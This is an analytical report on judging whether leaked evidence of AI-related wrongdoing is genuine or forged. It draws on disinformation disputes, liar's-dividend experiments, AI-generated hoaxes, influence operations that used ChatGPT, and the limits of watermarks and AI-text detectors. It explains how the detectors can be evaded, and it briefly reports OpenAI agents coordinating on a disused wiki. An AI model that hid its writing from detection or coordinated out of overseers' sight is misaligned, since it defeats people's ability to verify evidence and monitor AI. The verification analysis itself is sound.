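On 29 June 2022, Russia requested the second formal consultative meeting under Article V of the Biological Weapons Convention. After a brief opening session in August, the substantive meeting began in Geneva on 5 September, when Russia presented its case. *Conclusion of Article V Formal Consultative Meeting under the Biological Weapons Convention* (Price, 2022) reports that the United States and Ukraine replied before delegations from 89 countries. Price, the US State Department's spokesman, said the American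 delegation had "effectively exposed" Russian disinformation.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russia's alleged bioweapons claims have few supporters* reports that eight states gave Russia limited support and more than five times as many rejected the charge. But the final report recorded only that the meeting had reached no consensus. Consensus required every state's agreement, including Russia's, so the meeting could not clear the United States and Ukraine unless Russia accepted that it was wrong.

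In October Russia invoked Article VI, which lets a state that finds another in breach lodge a complaint with the Security Council. The complaint should include all possible evidence, and the convention's members promise to cooperate with any investigation the Council starts. Russia proposed a commission of the Council's fifteen members, so both the accuser and the accused would have been investigators.

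The Council rejected the proposal on 2 November. Russia and China voted for it; the United States, Britain and France voted against it; and the other ten members abstained. Lentzos writes in *Biological weapon allegations* that members did not find the evidence convincing. The three votes against did not count as a veto because the proposal fell far short of the nine votes it needed.

During the Korean War, the Soviet Union blocked an independent inquiry into its allies' charge. This time Russia asked for the investigation and could portray opposition as a cover-up. The Federation of American Scientists reports that Russian delegates did so at the convention's next review conference. They complained that the United States would not answer their questions, although its answers were on a UN website. They also showed a short film of supposed evidence, including crop-spraying drones and boxes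 with American aid stickers.

The Federation wants better tools for telling civilian research from military research, and a legally binding verification system. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors of its own, unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention. Inspectors could have given the many abstaining governments an independent finding to rely on, though they might not have changed Russia's position.

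### The hack of Donald Trump's 2024 campaign

In July 2024, an anonymous source using the name Robert began sending internal Trump campaign documents to reporters at *Politico*. One was a 271-page file on JD Vance's possible weaknesses, which the campaign had compiled from public information before Trump chose him as his running mate. The *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* also received material.

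On 10 August the campaign said that hackers had stolen its files, and it blamed Iran. American security agencies agreed nine days later. In September a grand jury indicted three men whom prosecutors described as employees of Iran's Revolutionary Guards.

The newsrooms reported the hack but held back the files. *Politico* said the documents' origins were more newsworthy than their contents, and the *Washington Post*'s executive editor also doubted that the material was newsworthy enough. Many journalists regretted how eagerly the press had used the emails stolen from the Democrats in 2016. Forgery was not the main worry, since two people familiar with the Vance file had told *Politico* that it was authentic. Some critics saw a double standard that now protected a Republican. On 26 September the independent journalist Ken Klippenstein published the Vance file, arguing that readers should be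 able to judge it for themselves.

The editors' decision was defensible for a file made largely from public information, because readers lost little while they waited. It would be much harder to defend for an authentic order to train a forbidden AI system, because the public would have a strong interest in knowing about the order even if a hostile intelligence service had stolen it. Newsrooms could report both the theft and the contents, and leave out private details irrelevant to the accusation.

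### The liar's dividend

The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron introduced the term "liar's dividend" in a 2019 article on deepfakes. They argued that as people learn how convincing fakes can be, someone caught on a real recording can more plausibly call it fake.

Politicians already dismiss genuine evidence as fake. The Brennan Center's *Deepfakes, Elections, and Shrinking the Liar's Dividend* describes an Indian politician who said that embarrassing recordings of him were AI-generated, although research teams agreed that at least one was authentic. Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, used the same tactic against written evidence, dismissing an Amnesty International report by saying that "you can forge anything these days".

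*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the dividend as a problem in probability. Suppose that some genuine recordings carry a digital signature that a forger cannot copy, and that a recording without one has passed a test for AI-generated material. Let π be the share of recordings in circulation that are fake, *c* the share of genuine recordings that are signed, *s* the share of fakes that the test catches, and *f* the share of genuine recordings that it wrongly flags. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the unsigned recording is genuine is:

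(1 − π)(1 − *c*)(1 − *f*) / [(1 − π)(1 − *c*)(1 − *f*) + π(1 − *s*)]

The liar's dividend is the probability that an unsigned recording is fake even though it passed the test. In one example, a fifth of recordings are fake, and the test catches 90 per cent of fakes and wrongly flags 5 per cent of genuine recordings. If nobody signs recordings, the dividend is about 3 per cent. If 90 per cent of genuine recordings are signed, it rises to 21 per cent. With the same share signed and a weaker test that catches only 70 per cent of fakes, it reaches 44 per cent.

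Signatures protect the recordings that have them and cast doubt on the rest. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls this "a price on not signing", which seems fair when the person who made a recording could have signed it. But a whistleblower who photographs a memo on an office screen does not have that choice. If AI companies began to sign all their internal records, a guilty company could cite the missing signature to reject the photograph.

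### Experiments on false claims of forgery

In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested Chesney and Citron's prediction about how people would react. Their five online experiments, run between February 2021 and November 2022, included 15,287 American adults. Each participant learned of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had made an insensitive or embarrassing remark. Most read about it, while 3,467 watched a video.

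The researchers then randomly assigned the politician's response. In four of the experiments, some participants saw no response and others saw one of two false claims that the story was misinformation. One claim stressed how hard it had become to know what was true, and the other blamed political opponents. Participants rated their willingness to support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician, and the researchers combined the answers into one score.

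The table gives the change in that score compared with no response, in standard deviations. Political psychologists often call an effect of 0.1 small and 0.2 medium.

| False claim | Text, first study (2021) | Text, fourth study (2022) | Text, four studies combined | Video, first study (2021) | Video, fourth study (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can be sure what is true | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.17 | No significant effect | No significant effect |
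| Opponents are behind the story | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.21 | No significant effect | 0.14 |

In the first study, about 44 per cent of people who read the story and saw no response said they would not support the politician. Either false claim reduced this to between 32 and 34 per cent. The claims also swayed supporters of the opposing party, which the researchers had not expected.

It is less clear that the claims changed what people believed. In the fifth study, 44 per cent of participants who saw no response believed the politician had made the remark, compared with 36 and 35 per cent of those who saw the two false claims. Earlier studies used a vaguer question and found no significant change. Some participants may have believed the story but liked the politician more for fighting back. That reaction would help an AI company with public opinion but should matter much less to a regulator deciding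 whether a memo is genuine.

Any denial might have worked, whether or not it mentioned misinformation. In the third study, claiming misinformation raised support for the politician by 0.10 standard deviations more than apologizing did. It also did slightly better than a plain denial, but the difference of 0.06 could easily have been chance. Schiff and colleagues acknowledge that liars may have gained as much before deepfakes existed. Their experiments establish that false denials can increase a politician's support, but not that the existence of fakes makes those denials more effective.

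*Cryptographic Deniability* comes closer to testing that. Its 1,200 participants acted as jurors in the trial of a fictional politician who was accused of taking a bribe and denied sending incriminating messages. A denial without supporting evidence had little effect. Participants were much more likely to believe the denial if they could use a tool for forging screenshots of messages, or learned that one existed. This result supports Chesney and Citron's argument, and it concerns written evidence, which most leaks from an AI company would contain.

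People may have resisted the denials of video because they trust what they can see. The experiment's wording may also have mattered, since a politician who denied a written story said only that it was false, while one who denied a video had to claim it was a deepfake. Schiff and colleagues suggest that the exception in 2022 might reflect growing awareness of deepfakes or the partisan mood just after that year's elections.

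Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, showed 182 German participants a genuine video of one of two American politicians slurring their words, together with a claim that the politician was drunk. The participants then read either an apology or a false statement that the video was a deepfake. Those who read the deepfake statement were more inclined to think the video had been manipulated. They also rated the politicians' leadership ability higher, at an average of 4.39 and 4.07 for the two politicians on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 2.97 and 3.01 among those who read the apology.

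This is a large effect, but it does not overturn the earlier result for video. Every participant read either a deepfake claim or an apology, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of lying from the damage from confessing to being drunk at work. The study's analysis suggests that this damage was important, since only about a sixth of the difference in ratings was associated with greater doubt about the video. Most participants were students, and none could vote for the politicians they were judging.

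Loyalty can make people doubt a video even when nobody has denied it. Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025) found in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* that participants often mistook authentic videos for deepfakes when the videos showed a politician from their own party in a scandal. Citizens might be just as reluctant to believe real evidence that their own country had broken an AI rule.

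In *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, Dan (2025) studied the opposite problem, fakes that damage an innocent politician. Among 2,085 participants, fake scandal videos substantially harmed the politician's reputation, but text-only fakes did not. Together with the results of Schiff and colleagues, this suggests that a forged memo may persuade fewer people than a forged video, and that a guilty company can deny a genuine memo more easily than a genuine video.

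Fact-checking offers some protection. In the second study by Schiff and colleagues, a false claim of misinformation raised support by 0.08 standard deviations, and the gain disappeared when participants also read a fact-check that rejected the claim. The researchers had chosen scandals they knew to be real, and journalists with a leaked memo may lack that certainty.

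## Documents and insiders generated with AI, 2023 to 2026

Journalists used to have some reason to trust a long, technical leak, because few hoaxers would spend weeks on a fake. That reason weakened after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, which let anyone produce pages of plausible technical prose in minutes. A year later, people argued over a supposed leak from OpenAI, and much of the argument was about how long a forger would have needed to write it.

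### The encryption letter of November 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023, and he returned within days. On 22 November, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI researchers had made a breakthrough that worried some colleagues. The project was called Q* (pronounced "Q star"). Reuters reported that staff had sent the board a warning letter about it, but a person familiar with the matter told The Verge that the board never received one, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Board Didn't Receive A Letter About Q*.

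A little over eight hours after the first report, an anonymous user posted a different letter on 4chan. It was a partly redacted image headed "RE: Q-451-921". It described a system called QUALIA, which readers took to be OpenAI's. The system had supposedly studied statistics and codebreaking and then decrypted a message protected by AES-192 without the key. AES-192 is a version of the standard that protects bank transfers and government files, and it has about 6 × 10<sup>57</sup> possible keys. According to the letter, someone had also informed "NSAC", apparently the Colorado branch of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American codebreaking agency.

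Believers pointed out that the author used technical terms correctly and mentioned TUNDRA, an obscure NSA project. TUNDRA was a real project to find new statistical attacks on ciphers such as AES, and it appeared in secret documents that *Der Spiegel* published in 2014. Robert Graham, who later tested the Podesta emails, noted at the time that it was an undergraduate student project. The documents had been public for nine years when the author mentioned TUNDRA, so the reference showed only that the author had read them or read about them.

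The believers' other argument was that nobody could have written such a good fake in eight hours. They considered how likely a hoaxer was to produce the letter, but not how likely a real insider was to post it on 4chan and then say nothing more. Thousands of people capable of writing a hoax had read the news about Q*, and only the most convincing attempt would have attracted attention. A chatbot could also have supplied the jargon quickly, though nobody has shown that one did.

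A week later The Verge asked Altman about the reported breakthrough, and he declined to comment on "that unfortunate leak". Some people who believed the 4chan letter took this as support for it, although the question was about the news reports. A genuine leak had made an unrelated document look more credible, much as the unaltered files in a tainted leak make the altered ones look more credible.

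Nobody has identified who wrote the letter. Most people who have examined it consider it a hoax, which seems right, though no one has proved it. The image came with no original, email signature or history that an examiner could check. An insider with access to such a system could have demonstrated it convincingly by inviting strangers to encrypt a message and then publishing the decrypted text, but nobody offered to do this.

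### The food-delivery hoax of January 2026

In early January 2026 a new Reddit user called Trowaway_whistleblow claimed to be a software engineer about to leave a food delivery company, which he did not name. Casey Newton, the journalist who exposed him, describes the hoax in Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit*.

According to the post, the company slowed ordinary deliveries to make priority orders look faster, and it charged customers a "regulatory response fee" that paid for lobbying against drivers' unions. It also gave drivers a "desperation score". If a driver accepted every $3 order late at night, the system would label him desperate and stop showing him better-paid work.

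The accusations resembled things delivery companies had really done, including DoorDash's past misuse of drivers' tips and Uber's secret system for evading law enforcement. The post received about 86,000 upvotes, and a screenshot of it had more than 36 million views on X. Axios' *DoorDash responds to AI hoax* reports that senior executives at DoorDash and Uber publicly denied that the post was about their companies. These denials could not settle the matter, because a guilty company would probably have denied it too.

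Newton wrote to the user, who replied nine minutes later on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The man would not give his name but sent a photograph of what looked like an Uber Eats employee badge. The next morning he sent an 18-page paper titled "AllocNet-T: High-Dimensional Temporal Supply State Modeling". It was dated 14 October 2024, had "Confidential" on every page and named an Uber "Marketplace Dynamics Group" as its source.

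The paper fooled Newton at first. Its charts, diagrams and formulas looked like those in AI papers he had read, and he lacked the technical knowledge to see that they were nonsense. He also admits to wishful thinking, since he was about to return from holiday and wanted a scoop. The paper supported every claim in the post, even those unrelated to the score. It also proposed using Apple Watch data to find drivers in distress, and listening through their phones for crying or arguments to adjust their pay.

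The source said that other reporters had the paper too and asked when Newton would publish. When Newton asked for a current or former colleague who could explain it, the source answered "Not really". Newton then began to check what the source had given him.

1. He uploaded the badge to Google's chatbot, Gemini, which can detect an invisible watermark called SynthID in images that Google's AI tools have produced. The answer was that Google AI had generated or edited most or all of the image.
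2. He told the source that he needed his name and LinkedIn profile before going any further. The source replied "Thats ok. Bye" and deleted his Signal account a few hours later.
3. He showed the paper to a former engineer at a ridesharing company, who found various mistakes. Such companies run experiments and describe each one in a narrowly focused document, the engineer explained, and they do not write the way this paper was written.

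Either of the first two checks could have misled Newton on its own. The source had offered to blur his name on the badge, and a real employee who used a Google tool to do that might have produced the same watermark. A real employee might also have refused to identify himself out of fear. The engineer's reading was better evidence because it concerned the paper itself and did not depend on which software the hoaxer had used.

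The engineer's claim that companies do not put sinister plans in writing was less reliable than his other points, because some companies do. Uber's system for evading officials became public in 2017 partly because employees gave internal documents to the *New York Times*. An examiner who dismissed every memo that seemed too incriminating would reject some genuine leaks.

Ordinary readers also had good reasons to doubt the post. It was in much better English than the author's replies to comments, and he claimed to be hiding his identity by using a library's wifi, which several people thought was an odd precaution for a software engineer. Newton never learned who he was. Alexios Mantzarlis, who writes about digital deception, told Newton it was probably a prank. The watermark ties the badge to Google's software, and the evidence that AI also wrote the paper is circumstantial but strong.

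Later that month, a fake police report about protests on 24 January circulated in Romania. OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Police Document Spreads Misinformation in Romania*, itself an AI-generated summary, mentions errors and inconsistencies in the document but does not specify them. The Romanian police were better placed than Newton to recognize a forgery because they knew what they had written.

### Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines

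The food-delivery hoaxer produced a badge and a paper but no colleagues to vouch for them. On 8 October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* exposed two operations that had put more effort into the people supposedly behind their material. OpenAI called the Russian operation Dark Clark and the Iranian one Bogus Bylines, and banned the ChatGPT accounts involved.

Dark Clark targeted several Latin American countries and mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Its operators forged both documents and recordings:

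- In Peru, they claimed to have used a fake email address to pose as Lima's regional education authority and told schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera. Many Poles revile Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. According to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), a Peruvian outlet confirmed that one such event took place, and a Polish report about it drew a response from a member of the European Parliament.
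- In Ecuador, they circulated a recording in which a Ukrainian consul supposedly insulted Ecuadorians. They also claimed to have tricked schools into swearing loyalty to the president, the Ukrainian news site Glavcom reports, and OpenAI found matching news stories and a denial from the education ministry.
- In Bolivia, during anti-government protests in May, they circulated a recording of a supposed water company employee. According to 24 Chasa, a Bulgarian newspaper, he warned that the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The government issued a denial.

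Unlike most of the forgeries described so far, the Peruvian emails caused real events. A reporter who checked whether a school had held the event would have found that it had, but whoever asked for it had used a false identity.

The operators also ran a research organisation, the Social Research Center, through an invented manager called Mia Clark. According to Lautman's *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*, they used her name to hire, pay and direct researchers in Latin America. The centre published more than 60 articles, many based on original research. OpenAI concluded that the staff "had no idea that they were working for a Russian operation", as quoted in CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*.

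Newton's demand for a name and a professional profile would not have exposed the centre so easily. Its researchers had real names and careers, and they could have given false answers about their employer that they believed were true. An investigator would have had to ask who hired them and whether anyone had ever met her.

The Bogus Bylines operation used seven invented journalists, and most of their articles were about the war between the United States and Iran. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT is already being weaponized to publish war propaganda in US newsrooms* explains the method. The operators gave ChatGPT an English draft and a publication's submission rules, asked it to edit the draft to fit the rules, and then asked it to write an email to the editor. OpenAI found almost 100 articles published in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026.

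One article reached the *Port St. Joe Star*, a Florida newspaper, through PeaceVoice, an organisation that had supplied the paper with articles for years. The publisher trusted PeaceVoice, so he did not check who the writer was. In another case, The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that Instagram's own information placed the account of Ervin B. Hoskins, a supposed American freelance writer, in Iran. Any editor could easily have checked this before publishing him.

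AI played a smaller part in these operations than the examples suggest. The Russians used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors, and less often to produce fakes. OpenAI wrote that both operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Darren Linvill, who studies such campaigns at Clemson University, told NPR that AI mattered more to the Iranians, because it gave them English authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. Fakti.bg's *Iranian and Russian networks used ChatGPT for propaganda* adds that the Russian operators used the model to adapt some fake documents and audio scripts to a country's language and institutional style. Without such help, a forger might have made the kind of language mistake that helped expose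 the Qatari papers.

These are OpenAI's own findings. Only the company can see the banned accounts' conversations, so outsiders cannot check how it connected the accounts to Russia and Iran or what it left out. The published articles, fact-checks and official denials, which are public, support its account of what the operations did. OpenAI rated Dark Clark's impact at five on a six-point scale, the highest rating it has given to an operation it disrupted, but warned against taking the operators' own claims at face value. The operators had asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for, so their reports to their superiors were genuine documents with partly false contents.

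OpenAI did not name a Russian agency, and it could not identify the Iranian group, which behaved like a commercial firm working for a client. Hindustan Times' *Iranian operatives used AI to plant fake stories in US media* rightly notes that this does not establish that Iran's government directed the campaign. OpenAI could investigate only because both groups used its service. If they had run a downloadable model on their own computers, OpenAI would have had no conversations to read.

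In June 2026, OpenAI reported on a group of accounts that used ChatGPT to produce comments criticising American tariffs. The group was connected to a network of probably fake social media accounts, which had apparently also claimed that someone had compromised ChatGPT users' data. OpenAI called the claim "entirely false". OpenAI is best placed to know, but it is also the accused party, and a regulator would want to see its security records before agreeing.

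### Watermarks, content credentials and text detectors

A SynthID watermark helped Newton because the hoaxer had used Google's software and had not removed the mark. Google began letting the public check images for SynthID through Gemini in November 2025, only weeks before the hoax. When one of Google's tools makes an image, a neural network slightly changes the pixels in a pattern people cannot see. A second network is trained to recognise the pattern, even in cropped or compressed images.

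Google's watermark for text changes how a language model chooses words. The model normally gives each possible next word a probability and draws one at random. With the watermark, the software draws several candidates and scores them using a secret key and the preceding few words. A knockout tournament between the candidates then decides which one goes into the text. The result reads normally, but its words have higher scores than chance would produce.

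In a simplified version of the watermark, the key labels half of all possible words "high" at each point in a text, and a detector checks whether the text has more high words than chance would produce. Ordinary writing of *n* words would contain about *n*/2 high words, with a standard deviation of √*n*/2. If 130 words out of 200 are high, the total is more than four standard deviations above the expected 100, which would happen by chance less than once in 50,000 texts. The same share in a 20-word text, 13 high words, would occur by chance about once in eight texts. The watermark is therefore much less useful for a two-line message than for a long report. It also weakens when someone rewrites or translates the text, and only someone with access to the key can look for it.

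Content credentials attach a signed history to a file. The standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. A camera or editing program that supports the standard records what made the file, when, and what edits followed. The device or program then signs this record and a hash of the contents, much as a mail server signs an email with DKIM.

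However, anyone can remove the record. Many websites strip it when a user uploads a file, and a screenshot is a new file without it. A missing credential is therefore almost no help in judging an anonymous leak. A valid one can mislead too, because a camera will sign a genuine photograph of a forged memo on a computer screen.

AI-text detectors examine the writing itself, so they need no mark. Older ones often measure perplexity, or how poorly a language model predicts the words. If the model gives the *N* words of a text the probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>*N*</sub>, the perplexity is (*p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × … × *p*<sub>*N*</sub>)<sup>−1/*N*</sup>. For example, a text whose words each had a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. Low perplexity suggests that a machine wrote the text, but people also write predictably, especially in formal reports or a second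 language. Researchers at Stanford found in 2023 that seven detectors wrongly flagged, on average, 61 per cent of English essays by non-native speakers. Newer detectors learn the difference from large collections of human and AI writing.

| Method | Plain text copied from a document | Screenshot | File from a tool that adds no mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID for images | Nothing to check | Often survives, but may not | Finds nothing |
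| SynthID for text | Works if the passage is long and little changed | Works once someone extracts the words | Finds nothing |
| C2PA credentials | Lost | Lost | None to check |
| AI-text detector | Works best on long passages | Works once someone extracts the words | Can still work, with errors |

Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would not show whether a leaked memo was forged. The head of research at an AI laboratory may well ask a chatbot to draft a memo, then approve it and send it. The detector would correctly flag that authentic memo as AI-written, and it would not flag a forgery written without AI. AI authorship is useful evidence mainly when it contradicts what the source has claimed, as when a supposed photograph of a badge turns out to have come from an image generator.

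### How often people and software are wrong

In 2024 Naushad UzZaman, a co-founder of the detection company Blackbird.AI, said reliable detection did not exist and probably never would, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*. Later tests suggest he was too pessimistic about detection in long passages of ordinary prose.

Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer (2025) asked people to identify which of 300 non-fiction articles were written by AI. Half were. People who rarely used chatbots did little better than guessing. But the majority vote of five people who often used chatbots for writing was wrong about only one article. These readers noticed words that AI often uses and formulaic structures, and they did well even when the researchers had told the AI to disguise its style.

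Software can also detect AI-generated text accurately. Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas (2025) tested four detectors on reviews, news stories, novels and other writing. The best, a commercial product called Pangram, caught nearly all the AI passages while wrongly flagging no more than one in 200 human ones. An older open-source detector made far too many mistakes for serious use. Even Pangram's error rate would matter in a large leak, where it could wrongly flag up to about 50 of 10,000 genuine documents. Neither study included confidential technical reports, which are more formulaic than most of the material tested.

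Forgeries are harder to detect in pictures of documents. *AIForge-Doc* (2026) tested detectors on receipts and forms in which an AI image editor had changed details such as prices and dates. It measured how often a detector rated a forged document more suspicious than a genuine one, so guessing would score 50 per cent. A general detector of edited photographs scored 75 per cent, one designed for documents scored 56 per cent, and the AI model GPT-4o scored 51 per cent. These detectors would have been poor at finding a single added digit in a leaked test report.

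*GPT4o-Receipt* (2026) compared how well people and AI models detected receipts that were entirely fake. People were better at seeing visual flaws but worse at deciding which receipts were fake, because the most telling errors were in the arithmetic, with items that often did not add up to the total. An examiner can likewise recalculate every percentage and sum in a leaked evaluation report, though a careful forger can correct the figures before releasing it.

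Chatting with a supposed insider is no safer as a way to check that they are genuine. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (2025) had people chat by text for five minutes with a person and an AI model at the same time, then say which was human. When they told GPT-4.5 to play a particular character, participants chose it as the human 73 per cent of the time. The food-delivery hoaxer seems to have typed his own messages, which contained mistakes, and a chatbot might have written more convincing ones.

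### Length, detail and volume

Newton writes that for most of his career he would have found the 18-page paper highly credible, largely because it would have taken so long to make. His reasoning was sound then, but AI has since made a paper's length weaker evidence that a source is genuine. As an invented example, suppose that 20 in 100 genuine insiders could supply a long technical paper, but only 1 in 100 hoaxers would bother to write one. A genuine insider would then be 20 times more likely than a hoaxer to supply such a paper, a figure known as the likelihood ratio. If AI lets 20 in 100 hoaxers supply one too, the ratio falls to one, and the paper's length no longer helps a reporter distinguish an insider from a hoaxer.

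Technical vocabulary, good English and a polished biography have likewise become weaker evidence that a source is genuine. A forger still needs effort or luck to match records they have never seen, answer an expert's follow-up questions, and produce a colleague who will confirm the story and whom the reporter can identify independently. Dark Clark's researchers show that a determined organisation can hire real people, but this took wages and months of management.

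Governments can be misled as easily as journalists. According to the Hindustan Times, CNN reported in September 2026 that the US military nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of false AI-assisted intelligence that it was carrying nuclear components. Nothing in the brief account suggests that anyone meant to deceive the military, so the case is a warning about careless checking more than about forgery.

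A large number of documents is also no longer good evidence that a leak is genuine. A reporter who received fifty internal papers from one source could once assume that most were genuine, since nobody would invent so many. A chatbot can now write fifty that agree with one another, and checking them has not sped up nearly as much. Mantzarlis told Newton that the hoax took time away from real leads, and that some Russian influence operations send journalists false leads to waste their time. The former engineer who read the AllocNet-T paper could check a few more, but a newsroom that received several a week would have to leave some unread, and one of those might be genuine.

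## How a false AI breach could be staged

As of late November 2026, no one had publicly proved that a state had forged evidence of an AI breach. News organisations had exposed many fakes about AI companies, but these were hoaxes. The lack of a proven case is only mildly reassuring, because a forgery that fooled everyone would not have been exposed. States also had little to gain from such a forgery while the leading powers had no binding agreement with each other on AI red lines.

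A hoax from February 2026 shows how much staging a fake leak can involve. A Reddit user posing as a frustrated OpenAI employee posted what he said was the company's unaired Super Bowl advertisement, in which the actor Alexander Skarsgård handled a new OpenAI device. The story was plausible because OpenAI was developing a device. According to Génération-NT's *La fausse publicité OpenAI pour son hardware ChatGPT a berné tout internet*, the hoaxers also built a website of false news articles to support the story, and a co-founder of Reddit believed the leak. Geo News' *OpenAI's ‘leaked' Super Bowl ad with ear buds exposed as fake* adds that a week earlier, someone had offered the technology commentator Max Weinbach $1,146.12 to promote the video. OpenAI called the advertisement fake, and nobody has established who made it or why.

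### What a rival state could gain

A false accusation can be worth making even if inspectors eventually reject it, because the investigation takes time. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research institute RAND (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), discusses how inspectors should respond to inconclusive evidence. They could ask for an explanation or look more closely at the suspect site. In extreme cases, they could demand that the accused state switch off some or all of its AI computing clusters during the investigation, at a high economic cost. A rival whose laboratories were three months behind could catch up during a three-month pause.

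A forger might not need very strong evidence to trigger an inspection. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that no state has adopted, would allow challenge inspections (short-notice inspections of a suspected site) on "credible information about dangerous AI activities". It also relies heavily on whistleblowers and makes mistreating one a violation in itself. Honest insiders need that protection, but it would probably also cover a false insider until someone exposed him. A company that dismissed an employee for planting files could be accused of mistreating a whistleblower before it had answered the original accusation.

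A forger may also want to get a state sanctioned. Baker and colleagues consider imposing part of a penalty when evidence is ambiguous, so that a state cannot hide a serious violation among several doubtful ones. This makes sense against a state that cheats, but it would also reward a forger who creates doubt without proving a violation.

A state may also want an excuse to leave an agreement. The United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in August 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile. Russia denied this and accused the United States of violating the treaty. Forgery played no known part in that dispute, but a state that wanted to leave an AI agreement would need a similar accusation and might forge one if it had no true one. If the state had secretly broken the rule itself, a forged charge against its rival would also provide cover, since other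 governments might dismiss both accusations as propaganda.

### Genuine leaks from 2026

An examiner needs to know what genuine leaks look like before judging one to be forged. In March 2026 a faulty setting in Anthropic's content management system exposed nearly 3,000 internal documents, including drafts of a blog post about an unreleased model. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) describes two versions that later circulated online. One called the model Mythos, while the other called it Capybara in the title and main text but still used Claude Mythos in the subtitle. Both said the name was meant to evoke "the deep connective tissue that links together knowledge and ideas", an explanation that fits Mythos better than Capybara.

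Someone had probably replaced one candidate name with another and missed the subtitle. A sceptic could reasonably have taken the mismatch for a forger's mistake, but Anthropic told *Fortune* that the documents were early drafts and confirmed that it was testing the model. A contradiction within a document is poor evidence of forgery when ordinary editing could have caused it. A conflict with outside facts is much stronger evidence, because careless editing does not explain how a minister who left office in 1989 could sign a letter about Niger's uranium in 2000.

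Anthropic's confirmation applied to the files *Fortune* had seen. The copies online matched *Fortune*'s reporting, but someone could have used that reporting to forge a copy. An examiner would still need to compare the online copies with the files *Fortune* saw.

In April, The Verge obtained a four-page memo by Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer. According to Mint, she told staff that Anthropic had inflated its annual revenue rate of $30 billion by about $8 billion. Financial Express' *Microsoft is foundational but limiting* noted that OpenAI had not officially commented. This silence was some evidence that the memo was genuine, because OpenAI would have had good reason to disown a fake attack on a competitor. The Decoder's *OpenAI's leaked memo* reports that the memo also mentioned "Spud", the codename of an unreleased model. That was weaker evidence, because the press had published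 the codename in March and a forger could have copied it.

The memo was genuine, but it did not prove Dresser's accusation. Anthropic counts as revenue everything customers pay for its models through other companies' cloud platforms, including the platforms' commission, while OpenAI deducts its partner's share. Clubic's *OpenAI accuse Anthropic de gonfler ses revenus de 8 milliards de dollars* explains that American accounting standards permit both methods. If a competitor's internal memo accused a laboratory of training a forbidden model, an examiner would likewise have to ask what the memo's author knew and how they interpreted the rule.

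Some organizations never confirm whether leaked documents are theirs. The news agency RBC-Ukraine reports that Bloomberg obtained 73 internal documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian company under Western sanctions for its influence operations. Most had no company logo. European officials and disinformation researchers considered them genuine because of their content and style, which AI has made easier to imitate. Bloomberg also confirmed that 42 websites visible in the leaked screenshots existed and that almost all shared one Russian IP address. This was a better check, but a forger could have found the websites first and then made screenshots that included them. The check would have been stronger if the documents had led reporters to something outsiders could not have found.

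An accusation can also turn out to be true when no document has leaked. In September, researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had been coordinating on a disused German wiki. OpenAI confirmed the incident, according to *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (Constantin, 2026). The EU code of practice that OpenAI had signed set reporting deadlines, but not for this kind of event.

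Anthropic and OpenAI could confirm these stories without serious harm to themselves. A company facing sanctions would have a much stronger reason to deny a genuine leak.

### What each kind of evidence would have to match

| Evidence | What a false one would assert | Outside facts it must agree with | What the forger cannot control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memo or chat | A named manager approved a forbidden project | Staff roles, dates and the company's usual approval process | Copies held by recipients, and what those people say |
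| Evaluation report | A model did something forbidden in a test | The model's version history and its results in other tests | The result when someone repeats the test on the real model |
| Training log | The company trained a forbidden model on certain dates | The number of chips, their speed and their power use | Electricity meters and the cloud provider's bills |
| Model transcript | A model planned or carried out something forbidden | The model's release date, settings and usual behaviour | The provider's stored logs, and the output when someone reruns the model |
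| Model file | The accused company built this forbidden model | The size and structure of the company's other models | The numbers inside those other models |
| Live witness | An insider saw the breach or took part in it | Employment dates, duties and the names of colleagues | Payroll records and the colleagues' own answers |

If a forged memo describes a large project, many people would have known about that project had it been real. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in the technical papers for three well-known models and found 287 for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. Computing staff, suppliers and finance departments may also notice a forbidden project. An examiner can therefore question people whom the forger did not choose. If they know nothing, the accusation is less likely to be true, but it could still be, because a company might confine a forbidden project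 to a few loyal employees.

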